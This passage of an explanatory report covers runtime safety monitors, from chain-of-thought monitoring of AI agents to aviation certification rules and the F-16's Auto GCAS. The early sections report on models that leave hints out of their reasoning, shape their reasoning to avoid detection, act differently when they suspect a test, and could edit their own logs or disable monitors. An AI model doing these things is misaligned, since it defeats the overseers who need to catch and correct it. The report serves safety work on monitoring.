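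A probe shares more with the monitored system than an external classifier does, because it reads the system's activations. Its scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. These results show that probes and classifiers complement each other, but they don't show that a probe is independent of the model it monitors. If the model's activations contain no sign that a request is dangerous, the probe can't detect the danger. Probes also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did, and developers have to fit a new probe for each new model.

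### Language models that read reasoning and actions

Developers of AI agents commonly use one language model to watch another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor reads the agent's tool calls and often its *chain of thought*, the text in which the agent works through a problem before it acts. The monitor may need no training beyond what every language model gets, because developers can describe in a prompt what it should look for. It triggers when it reports a violation or gives a suspicion score above a set limit.

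An agent's chain of thought can reveal a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring the chain of thought alongside other safeguards, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor it might be fragile.

One weakness is that the text may leave out what influenced the agent. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that added hints to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These figures may exaggerate the problem. Zaman and Srivastava later found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations were faithful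 by other measures.

Reading an agent's reasoning can also make a monitor miss more violations. Exame reports a simulated security test by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked the work of GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Plausible explanations may have misled the monitor, and two models from one family may share blind spots, but OpenAI's documentation gives neither the cause nor the number of cases. Exame also mentions experiments in which the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main evidence. A cautious developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and stop the agent if either run raises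 an alarm.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

AISI defines *monitorability* as how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. It depends partly on whether a model can alter its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found that models were mostly bad at this, which the company considered reassuring. In one task, a model had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a success rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

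Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-5.5 Thinking changed its reasoning when told to in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Models have less control over longer reasoning, and these figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.3%.

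The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage saying that OpenAI tested the model under two conditions, one that did not influence its behaviour and one that gave it a reason to avoid detection. Financial Express reports that monitorability fell further when researchers told the model to avoid being monitored.

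OpenAI stresses that its concerns rest largely on tests in which it instructed the model to escape monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent text. It also says Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flags come from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, a model that is harder to monitor could receive fewer of them without behaving better.

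The trend will probably continue, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The study measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it controls the reasoning it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes improved problem-solving without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text from other models could increase control. In the March study, however, one form of reinforcement learning reduced control more than tenfold, so the details of the training seem to matter.

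Some outside experts worry more about architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything down. The experts mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. In December 2026, AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its own tests. OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations, which doesn't require the model to write its reasoning down.

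### What statistics can guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses past cases to choose a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose a monitor has given risk scores to 99 past cases in which a system was about to fail dangerously, and engineers set the trigger at the fifth-lowest score. If the next dangerous case comes from the same mix of circumstances, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 5% chance that it scores below the trigger and the monitor misses it. This works even for a poor monitor, though its trigger must be so low that it will raise many false alarms. Engineers can instead limit false alarms by calibrating on safe cases.

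The 5% is an average over all circumstances. If 5% of dangerous cases happen at night, a monitor could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the mix of circumstances changes, for instance when a car trained in California drives in snow.

Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent checks have a 63% chance of at least one. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, note that existing conformal methods can't control false alarms for a monitor that may stop the system at any moment. A conformal monitor was also very inaccurate in tests by Skurka and colleagues, who attribute this to its being designed for systems whose behaviour isn't random.

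Cao and colleagues' own method limits false alarms over a whole run. It tests a *barrier certificate*, a function B that gives every state of a system a danger score. A valid certificate meets three conditions:

- B is never negative;
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state;
- from any safe state, B does not rise on average in the next step.

The probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is then no higher than its starting score, so a robot that starts at 0.05 has at most a 5% chance. If B is a neural network, engineers can build it to satisfy the first two conditions. The third may fail because the training data was incomplete or a motor has worn out since.

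The monitor tests the third condition by betting against it. It starts with an imaginary capital of M = 1, and after each step

new M = M · (1 + λ · change in B),

where λ is a stake that the monitor fixes before the step. With λ = 2, a rise in B from 0.30 to 0.35 increases the capital by 10%. If the certificate is valid, no way of choosing the stakes makes a profit on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. For a false-alarm limit of α, the monitor therefore triggers when M reaches 1/α. The limit holds however often the monitor checks.

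The choice of stakes affects how quickly the monitor detects a problem. The simplest rule sets λ = 1/B, which makes M the current danger score divided by the starting score. With α = 5%, a run that starts with a score of 0.03 triggers an alarm when the score reaches 0.6, but a run that starts at 0.1 triggers one only at 2, although the system may already be unsafe at 1. Cao and colleagues raise the stake when the score has been rising recently and set it to zero when the score has been falling.

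They tested the method on a robot arm with a learned controller, which had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and place a bottle on a rack. They introduced faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. Stopping the arm at the first alarm, with the limit on false alarms set at α = 10%, reduced this to 40. A lower threshold early in the run reduced it further to 19, but raised the limit on false alarms to about 27%. The stops prevented little useful work, because the faults already kept the arm from finishing most of its tasks.

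The false-alarm limit assumes that the monitor observes the system's true state. It applies to each run separately, so at α = 10%, a thousand runs with a valid certificate could include about 100 false alarms. The limit also applies only while the certificate is valid. In one simulated system, a disturbance made the certificate invalid but never made the system unsafe. The monitor stopped 47% of the runs because it correctly rejected the certificate, although safety didn't require stopping them.

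The method does not limit how many hazards the monitor can miss. In some runs, the robot arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. Cao and colleagues say that their monitor tests the certificate and does not predict danger. Conformal prediction can limit misses, but only if future cases resemble past ones. Neither method shows how often a monitor will miss hazards when conditions change, and past data alone cannot show this for conditions nobody has recorded.

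### The case for and against learned monitors

Learned monitors can catch hazards that nobody knows how to define with rules. A list of forbidden words can't separate a chemistry lesson from instructions for a weapon, but Anthropic's classifiers could tell them apart well enough to raise the share of blocked attempts from 14% to 95%. For such hazards, the realistic alternative is often no monitor at all. Learned monitors are also fairly easy to extend, since developers can add a topic to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain.

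One objection to learned monitors is that nobody has specified exactly what they should do. Anthropic's constitution partly answers this, because people can read it and argue about what it allows and forbids. But nobody can prove that the trained classifier follows it, since formal proofs work only for small networks with well-defined inputs.

Learned monitors are also sensitive to changed conditions, as the error predictor for landing images was to noise. For language models, the test itself may be a changed condition. Exame reports that in an OpenAI study, six models wrote that they might be in a test during 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, but during only 5% to 24% of the real coding sessions examined. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the coverage that developers measure in tests may not apply in ordinary use.

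Finally, a learned monitor may make the same errors as the system it monitors, especially if both are language models. This objection and the one about changed conditions concern coverage, which developers can at least estimate from the failures they find. Both objections matter most when the learned monitor is the only protection.

### Monitors that can add stops but not cancel them

As with the payment gate described earlier, a learned monitor can work beside a fixed rule, adding stops but never cancelling the rule's.

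Suppose a fleet of cars has 100 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, and each causes an accident unless a monitor catches it. Suppose also that one false stop in a thousand causes an accident. The fixed rule catches 70 failures and makes 1,000 false stops, while the learned monitor catches 80 and makes 4,000 false stops. If they missed failures independently, both would miss 0.3 · 0.2 = 6% of them, and together they would catch 94. But some failures are hard for both, so suppose they both catch the same 65. Together they then catch 70 + 80 − 65 = 85. If 500 of their false stops coincide, together they make 1,000 + 4,000 − 500 = 4,500.

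| Design | Failures caught | False stops | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule alone | 70 | 1,000 | 30 + 1 = 31 |
| Learned monitor alone | 80 | 4,000 | 20 + 4 = 24 |
| Either can stop the car | 85 | 4,500 | 15 + 4.5 = 19.5 |
| Both must agree to stop it | 65 | 500 | 35 + 0.5 = 35.5 |

If the learned monitor could cancel the rule's stops, the car would stop only when both agreed, and there would be more accidents than with the rule alone. The difference is greater when conditions change. If the learned monitor catches nothing in fog, the car still has the fixed rule's 70% coverage when either monitor can stop it, but no coverage when both must agree.

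The learned monitor improves safety only if the extra stops are fairly harmless. In the example, it adds 3,500 false stops and prevents 15 accidents. If one false stop in 200 caused an accident, the added stops would cause 17.5 accidents, and the car would be safer without the learned monitor. Designers can reduce this harm by giving the learned monitor a milder fallback, such as slowing the car down or asking a person to approve an agent's next action.

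The landing experiment included combinations of this type, because any one of its monitors could reject an image. Adding the error predictor to the fixed rule reduced accepted dangerous images from 15.6% to 12.7% and increased rejected safe images from 15.9% to 20.3%, or about 1.5 more safe images rejected for each additional dangerous one. Also adding the unfamiliar-input detector reduced accepted dangerous images to 10.5%, but it rejected about five more safe images for each additional dangerous one.

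In Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier, the classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so a miss by the probe is final. This saves most of the computation. The probe's threshold is low enough that it flags about a hundred times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses. This arrangement would be a poor way to connect a learned monitor to a fixed rule, because the rule would check only the actions that the monitor had flagged. The fixed rule has to check every action directly, and the learned monitor must not be able to delay it or use up its computing time. The proof of the rule then remains valid when developers retrain or replace the learned monitor.

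## What standards and certifiers accept

A manufacturer whose product relies on a monitor usually has to convince an outside body that the arrangement is safe. For aircraft this is an aviation authority, and for factory machinery it may be an independent testing body. Some of their rules let a monitor compensate for a component that nobody can prove safe, while others give it only partial credit. Few rules single out learned monitors, but most make them hard to get approved by requiring evidence that developers of trained models can seldom produce.

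### Moving the burden of proof to the monitor

Developers of aircraft software first work out how much harm a failure could do. This sets the software's *assurance level*, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how thoroughly developers must document and check their work, and is not a measured failure rate.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why neural networks fit this system badly. Developers normally trace code back to written requirements, but nobody can say which requirement a particular weight in a network fulfils. Developers also have to show that their tests have exercised every part of the program. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage while proving almost nothing.

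ASTM International first published its standard F3269 for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, presents runtime assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for a function that developers cannot certify in the usual way. It lets the safety claim depend on a monitor more than any of the other aviation documents do.

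Under F3269, the designer first determines which assurance level the function would have needed without a monitor. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who include the chair of the group that revised the standard, the monitor, the switch, the input manager and the fallback must then all meet that level. Suppose a drone with a learned autopilot flies over a town, where a wrong command could crash it into a crowd. Without a monitor, the autopilot would need level A, and the developer cannot produce level A evidence for a neural network. The developer instead produces that evidence for parts small enough to meet level A, such as a program that checks height, speed and bank angle, and a simple controller that can bring the drone home.

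The monitor also needs trustworthy inputs. Under F3269, it may use assured data directly, but unassured data must first pass consistency checks. The drone's monitor therefore couldn't use the autopilot's height estimate without checking it.

For every condition in which the autopilot is supposed to fly, the standard also requires a monitor that can detect its mistakes and a fallback that can keep the drone safe. If either is missing, the designer has to develop it or rule out flying in that condition. If the simple controller can't handle winds above 12 m/s, for example, the drone has to stay on the ground in stronger winds, even if the learned autopilot flies well in them.

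In return, the manufacturer has much more freedom with the function itself. ASTM mentions products whose source code is unavailable and car components, which may have a long service history but lack the records that aviation requires. The manufacturer can also change the function after certification with little change to the approval.

The appendices work through several examples. One is a ground collision avoidance system like the one that saved the student pilot in the F-16. Another, from a software specialist at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, is an autopilot that keeps learning while it flies. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional fallback takes over, and the pilot can also disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. In a third example, a neural network learns how the real aircraft differs from its designers' model, and a human safety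 pilot is the fallback. In a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center, the monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it can't reach a populated one. In the examples that involve learning, the monitored function does the learning.

Nagarajan and colleagues define an assured function as one for which the manufacturer has "sufficient evidence" of acceptable performance. This definition doesn't depend on how the function was built, so it doesn't rule out a learned monitor. But a learned monitor for a level A function would need level A evidence. The developer turned to F3269 because it couldn't produce such evidence for a learned component, so it would face the same problem with a learned monitor.

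F3269 is voluntary, and an authority must accept its use for each particular aircraft. ASTM warns that the architecture will not suit every case. The standard does not cover hardware and software integration, where even a correct monitor can fail.

### NASA's stricter version

In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) present recommendations developed at NASA to inform the FAA and the writers of industry standards. They agree with F3269 that the monitor's assurance level must match the worst accident the monitor is meant to prevent. They add that this level must not be lower than the monitored system's, and that a monitor "does not replace or eliminate" the duty to assure the system itself. Under their recommendations, the drone's developer would need level A evidence for the monitor and would still have to assure the autopilot.

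Their reason is that safety depends on the system and its monitor together. The two may interact in unforeseen, hazardous ways, and a well-made system is an additional defence against this. They also point out that under F3269, designers should not use a monitor "as a substitute for poor complex function design". They argue that an assessor can only tell whether a design is poor by applying the usual assurance objectives to it.

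The earlier bound pA · (q + s) supports their position, where pA describes the system, q the monitor's possible faults and s the gaps in its specification. With the earlier values of q = 0.01 and s = 2/31, the bound is about 1 in 13,000 for a system that fails once in 1,000 demands. If the developer can show nothing about the system, pA could be as high as 1, and the bound is about 1 in 13. A monitor with gaps in its specification therefore can't support the whole claim by itself.

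However, NASA's approach leaves the developer of a learned autopilot with the problem of assuring the autopilot itself, which F3269 was meant to avoid. Brat and Pai acknowledge that machine learning raises unanswered assurance questions even with a monitor. If an authority insisted on full assurance of the autopilot, the monitor would make the drone safer but wouldn't help to get it approved.

Brat and Pai also go into more detail about the monitor. Among other things, they recommend that:

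- it is simpler to specify and validate than the monitored system;
- conditions that make the system fail do not disable the monitor;
- developers can trace each requirement to the monitor's code and back;
- the fallback is safe from any state in which the monitor may trigger it;
- the monitor records data for later analysis.

The recommendations call for independence only "to the extent possible", but the second is stricter because it rules out every shared cause that would disable both the monitor and the driving software. A monitor that uses the same camera as the driving software could fail this requirement.

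These recommendations don't expressly exclude learned monitors. They allow safety conditions in a probabilistic logic, which would suit a monitor that estimates the risk of a collision. Simplicity and traceability are harder for learned monitors to achieve. A second language model that watches an agent is hardly simpler than the agent. A linear probe is simple to compute, but its developers can't say which requirement each of its thousands of weights fulfils. A small network with a complete specification and a proof, like the braking monitor with one unit, would come closest to being both simple and traceable.

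### Europe's temporary limit on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the clearest limits on learned components. Its Concept Paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) isn't binding but shows applicants what to expect until formal rules exist. Applicants are supposed to provide *learning assurance*, evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model will also work on data it has not seen. They are also supposed to make the model's outputs understandable to the people who develop, certify and use it.

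EASA accepts that applicants may not fully achieve this, because they cannot always open the "AI black box" far enough. They may then reduce the remaining risk by monitoring the model's output and switching to "a traditional backup system". EASA is more likely to expect such a measure as the stakes rise and the model does more without a person. It may also specify how independent of the model the monitor must be.

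EASA gives a monitor only limited credit, however, stating that these measures are "solely meant to address a partial coverage" of learning assurance and explainability. An applicant can't use a monitor to make up for gaps in the safety assessment, in protection against attackers or in the review of ethical questions. EASA's position is therefore between the other two, because it lets a monitor compensate for some missing evidence about the model. Under F3269 a monitor can replace that evidence entirely, while Brat and Pai would not let it compensate for any.

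EASA also limits where machine learning may be used. At first, it will not accept applications in which the learned part or the software directly around it is at level A or B, and similar limits apply to air traffic control. Applicants may not avoid this limit by assigning a lower level to individual items within that part. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA restricts initial approvals to models trained on labelled examples before installation.

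The Concept Paper does not treat learned monitors separately, but a learned monitor is a machine-learning component, so the limit should apply to it. If the monitor protects against a catastrophic failure, both F3269 and NASA's recommendations would put it at level A, where EASA won't yet accept machine learning. If the worst outcome is less serious and the monitor needs only level C, it could be learned. In practice, this comes close to a ban on learned monitors, but only for the most dangerous functions. EASA gives a practical reason for the limit, the lack of experience and accepted methods, and says it will revisit it.

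### What EASA proposed in 2025 and 2026

EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it drafted in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the proposal allows for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", and a second notice was to follow in 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed the first notice among its recent work, but not a second.

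The conference paper applies the logic of monitoring to AI tools that aviation companies use on the ground. A tool may not need to be qualified if the company fully and independently verifies its outputs, but otherwise it does. Suppose a maintenance firm uses a neural network to find cracks in X-ray images. The network may need no qualification if inspectors examine every image themselves. If they look only at the images it flags, nobody checks the rest, so the firm has to show that the network rarely misses a crack.

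In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to *advanced automation*, in which the person responsible may be far away or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on Issue 03's opening chapters, describes two ways to oversee such systems. Either a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful person.

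The second option resembles a runtime safety monitor with a very broad task. A watchful pilot notices odd radio messages, strange noises and aircraft that aren't where they should be. A system that did the same would probably need learned parts, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that a monitor should be simpler than the system it checks. Fixed rules could check measurable quantities such as height and fuel.

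The essay also describes a proposal on *net safety benefit*, under which EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall. This would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. The proposal might help learned monitors in particular, because their only purpose is to prevent accidents. The developer would still have to show that the monitor prevents more harm than its false stops cause.

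### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from actual applications before it writes general rules. Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, as summarised by Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants should use existing methods unless these are clearly inadequate, and begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes once in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Its first approvals will focus on learned AI. Approval of the autopilot in F3269's appendix, which keeps learning in flight, would therefore have to wait, even though an FAA specialist wrote the example.

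In one early project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company deliberately chose a function at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. It gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data and process. The two sides then agreed in writing on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations.

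The agreement shows that the FAA will consider evidence about data and tests instead of line-by-line traceability. It is a weak precedent for learned monitors, though, because a pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation, but there may not be enough time for anyone to act if a monitor fails to stop a dive.

Both agencies also look to a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, whose planned standard for machine learning in aviation is numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The group was still writing it when EASA published Issue 02, and EASA intended to use it to specify in more detail what evidence is acceptable.

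### Industrial and road standards

Makers of industrial control systems work with IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety electronics and software. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The 2010 edition rates software techniques for each level, and it rates artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. This rating is older than most of today's neural networks and covers only fault correction, but that is close to what a learned monitor does. A developer may depart from the rating with a documented justification.

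The main obstacle for a learned monitor is that the standard requires evidence about how the developers specified, designed and checked the software, and a good test record does not replace that evidence. A learned monitor could meet the limit on failures. For a protection system that rarely has to act, SIL 2 allows a failure on up to 1 in 100 demands, and about 300 trials without a failure would support that rate at 95% confidence.

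ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is an attempt to fit AI into this framework. It sorts AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs additional methods, which developers can identify, and no adequate methods are known for the third. The braking monitor with one unit might belong in the first class, while a language model that judges whether a message is manipulative would probably belong in the third. As a technical report, it explains options but imposes no requirements. A more formal specification, TS 22440, is meant to build on it.

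For cars, ISO 26262 lets developers divide a safety requirement between two channels. Its safety levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A developer can split an ASIL D requirement into two parts at level B, or into one at level C and one at level A. The developer can also keep one channel at level D and develop the other under ordinary quality management, with no safety level. In every case, the developer must show that the two channels are sufficiently independent.

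A carmaker could therefore develop learned driving software under ordinary quality management and put the whole ASIL D requirement on a braking monitor. As with F3269, the burden of proof moves to the monitor. When one channel performs the normal function and the other is a safety mechanism, ISO 26262 recommends giving the safety mechanism the higher of the two levels. The standard's rationale is that safety mechanisms are generally smaller and less complex, which is true of a stopping-distance rule but not of a second neural network.

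If a system is split into two learned channels at level B, neither channel would need the strictest evidence, but the two must be independent. Independence is hard to show for two networks that may fail on the same difficult images.

Two newer documents deal with learned components more directly. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on AI in road vehicles. Developers have to argue that the AI is safe enough, using evidence about the data, the training, the tests and the vehicle's operation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case but no particular architecture. Under either document, a developer can propose a learned monitor, and whether it is accepted depends on how convincing the argument is.

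### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, explicitly covers learned safety components and permits them. Its list of products that need special scrutiny includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The list also includes machines with such a system built in, but only that system needs the special scrutiny. As adopted, the regulation applies these rules from January 2027.

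For products in this category, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products, even if it follows a recognised standard. For example, a light curtain stops a press when a worker's hand interrupts a beam, and its manufacturer may assess it without outside help if it fully applies the relevant European standards. But if the device that stops the press is a camera with a neural network that continues to learn in the factory, a notified body must assess it, even if it is more reliable than the light curtain.

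The regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system keep the machine within its defined task and space, and that people be able to correct the machine at any time. Manufacturers must enable the system to record data about its safety decisions and keep this data for a year. An authority could use these records to check whether the monitor missed dangers or stopped the press needlessly.

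How many learned monitors this covers depends on what "self-evolving" means. The term clearly includes a monitor that keeps learning after installation, but it is debatable whether it includes one that the manufacturer trains and freezes beforehand. If the term excludes frozen monitors, most of the monitors described so far would not be subject to the stricter procedure, because their developers fix the parameters before use.

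### The answers compared

| Regime | Can a monitor carry the safety claim? | What the monitor needs | May it be learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Yes, wherever a monitor and a fallback are available | The level the monitored function would have needed | Not excluded, but hard to prove at high levels |
| NASA's recommendations (Brat and Pai) | No, the monitored system keeps its own duties | At least the system's level, greater simplicity, traceable code | Not excluded, but few would qualify |
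| EASA, Issue 02 | In part, where evidence about the model is incomplete | A safety assessment and possibly independence | Not at levels A and B for now |
| FAA roadmap | Case by case | Evidence agreed with the applicant | No general rule, and low-risk functions come first |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Yes, as a separate safety function | Evidence for its integrity level | AI fault correction "not recommended" from SIL 2 |
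| ISO 26262 | Yes, by dividing the requirement | Independence and usually the higher level | No ban, but independence is hard to show |
| UL 4600 | Yes, if the safety case supports it | A convincing argument with evidence | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Depends on the machine's risk assessment | Outside assessment if it is self-evolving | Yes, under the stricter procedure |

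All these regimes assume that the manufacturer can say what the product is for and where it will operate. A developer who applied F3269 to a general-purpose language-model agent would have to list everything the agent may do and provide a monitor and a fallback for each action. This is feasible for payments, but no monitor for writing messages has comparable evidence behind it. The developer would therefore have to forbid the agent from sending messages that could do serious harm, which would remove much of what people use it for.

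EASA's proposed Issue 03 makes a similar distinction. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposal covers AI for specific jobs in defined contexts and places artificial general intelligence "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". It allows large language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be. An airline might therefore get approval for a language model that drafts maintenance notes long before anyone approves one to monitor an autopilot.

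## Fitting a monitor to a system already in use

Engineers who plan a monitor together with the rest of a product can design the product to accommodate it. A *retrofit* adds the monitor later, to a system whose designers may never have expected one, so its success depends heavily on what that system already provides.

### What a retrofit needs

The monitor needs a point where it can intercept the system's outputs before they take effect. In a car with electronic brakes, engineers can put a selector ahead of the brake controller. If an agent's tool calls all pass through one program, the monitor can intercept them there. An agent that can write and run its own scripts has many ways to act without going through such a program, and the engineers have to block those first.

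The monitor also needs reliable inputs. A retrofitted monitor often has to use the sensors already installed, so a sensor fault can affect both the monitor and the system it monitors. For a software agent, the equivalent input is the log of its actions, which may be false if the agent can edit it.

The monitor must have time to act, and old equipment can use up much of that time. In the braking example, an older computer that delayed the monitor's command by another 0.3 s would add 4.5 m to the stopping distance.

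A fallback must also be available. Every car has brakes to fall back on, but a company that has replaced its payment clerks with an agent may have nobody left to take over when a monitor halts the agent.

Finally, the monitor has to stay on, so the monitored system must be unable to disable it, and the people who work with it must not want to turn it off.

### How Auto GCAS rescues a pilot

The US Air Force's F-16s met these conditions only after decades of work. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes a quarter of the Air Force's fighter losses over forty years to such crashes. Cockpit warnings had not solved the problem because they had to sound early enough for the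 pilot to react, which led to so many needless warnings that pilots learned to ignore them. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force and NASA therefore developed Auto GCAS, which monitors and overrides a human pilot. It is the system that pulled up the unconscious student's F-16 over Arizona.

On every cycle, Auto GCAS calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. To recover, the aircraft would roll to wings level and then pull up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The system locates the aircraft on a stored map of terrain heights and scans a fan-shaped area ahead, which bends into any turn. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a simple side view of the ground. If the recovery path touches the ground in this view, the system takes control. According to Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet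 with Auto GCAS survivor*, it keeps pulling up until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. The pilot then gets control back.

Because the system checks the recovery path, it can wait until recovery is about to become impossible. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s, so that it loses 141 m of height every second. If the roll takes 1.5 s, the aircraft falls 212 m in that time. The pull then bends its path into a curve with a radius of about v²/(4g), or 1,020 m, since one of the five g only offsets the aircraft's weight. While levelling out, it loses another

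1,020 · (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 300 m.

The recovery must therefore begin at least 510 m above flat ground, or 3.6 s before the aircraft would hit it.

This manoeuvre suits fighters, which have enough thrust to climb steeply. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions of the system, explains that slower aircraft with less power need at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. A monitor for these aircraft also has to choose among them.

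### Why avoiding false stops ranked above preventing crashes

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its three main requirements, from most to least important: it must not cause an accident, it must not keep the pilot from carrying out the mission, and it must prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might conflict with either of the first two, the system stays inactive. The FAA VAIL Project gives the example of a monitor that cannot verify which way up the aircraft is. It should do nothing, because intervening might pull the aircraft into the ground.

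This order makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and may do so if it keeps interfering. If a monitor could prevent 98% of crashes but half the pilots turned it off, it would prevent only about 49%. A monitor that could prevent 90% but interfered so little that every pilot left it on would save many more aircraft.

The developers measured in flight how early an automatic recovery could begin without annoying the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The *nuisance budget* is the time between the earliest moment pilots would accept an automatic recovery and the last moment it would still succeed.

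In the example, if pilots accepted a recovery that started 4.6 s before impact, the budget would be 1 s. The designers would have to fit every safety margin into that second, including those for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path. The aircraft descends 141 m per second, so the margins could total at most 141 m. If navigation were less accurate, the system would sometimes have to act earlier than pilots would accept or too late to prevent a crash.

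Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended mainly on the absence of false alarms. The pilots liked a display of two arrows that move together as a recovery approaches. But Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground, or take more risks because they expect the system to save them. A monitor may therefore do less good once pilots change how they fly in response to it.

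### What the system has achieved

Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that operates its fighters, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests resembled real emergencies, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In 2021 the laboratory had counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's count as 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

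Such counts depend on judging whether the pilot would have recovered without help. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves of F-22s, a different fighter, while Lockheed Martin considered only one definite. A count of crashes avoids this problem. The FAA VAIL Project states that F-16s with the system had no crashes of this kind for more than eight years after its installation.

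### What the old aircraft allowed

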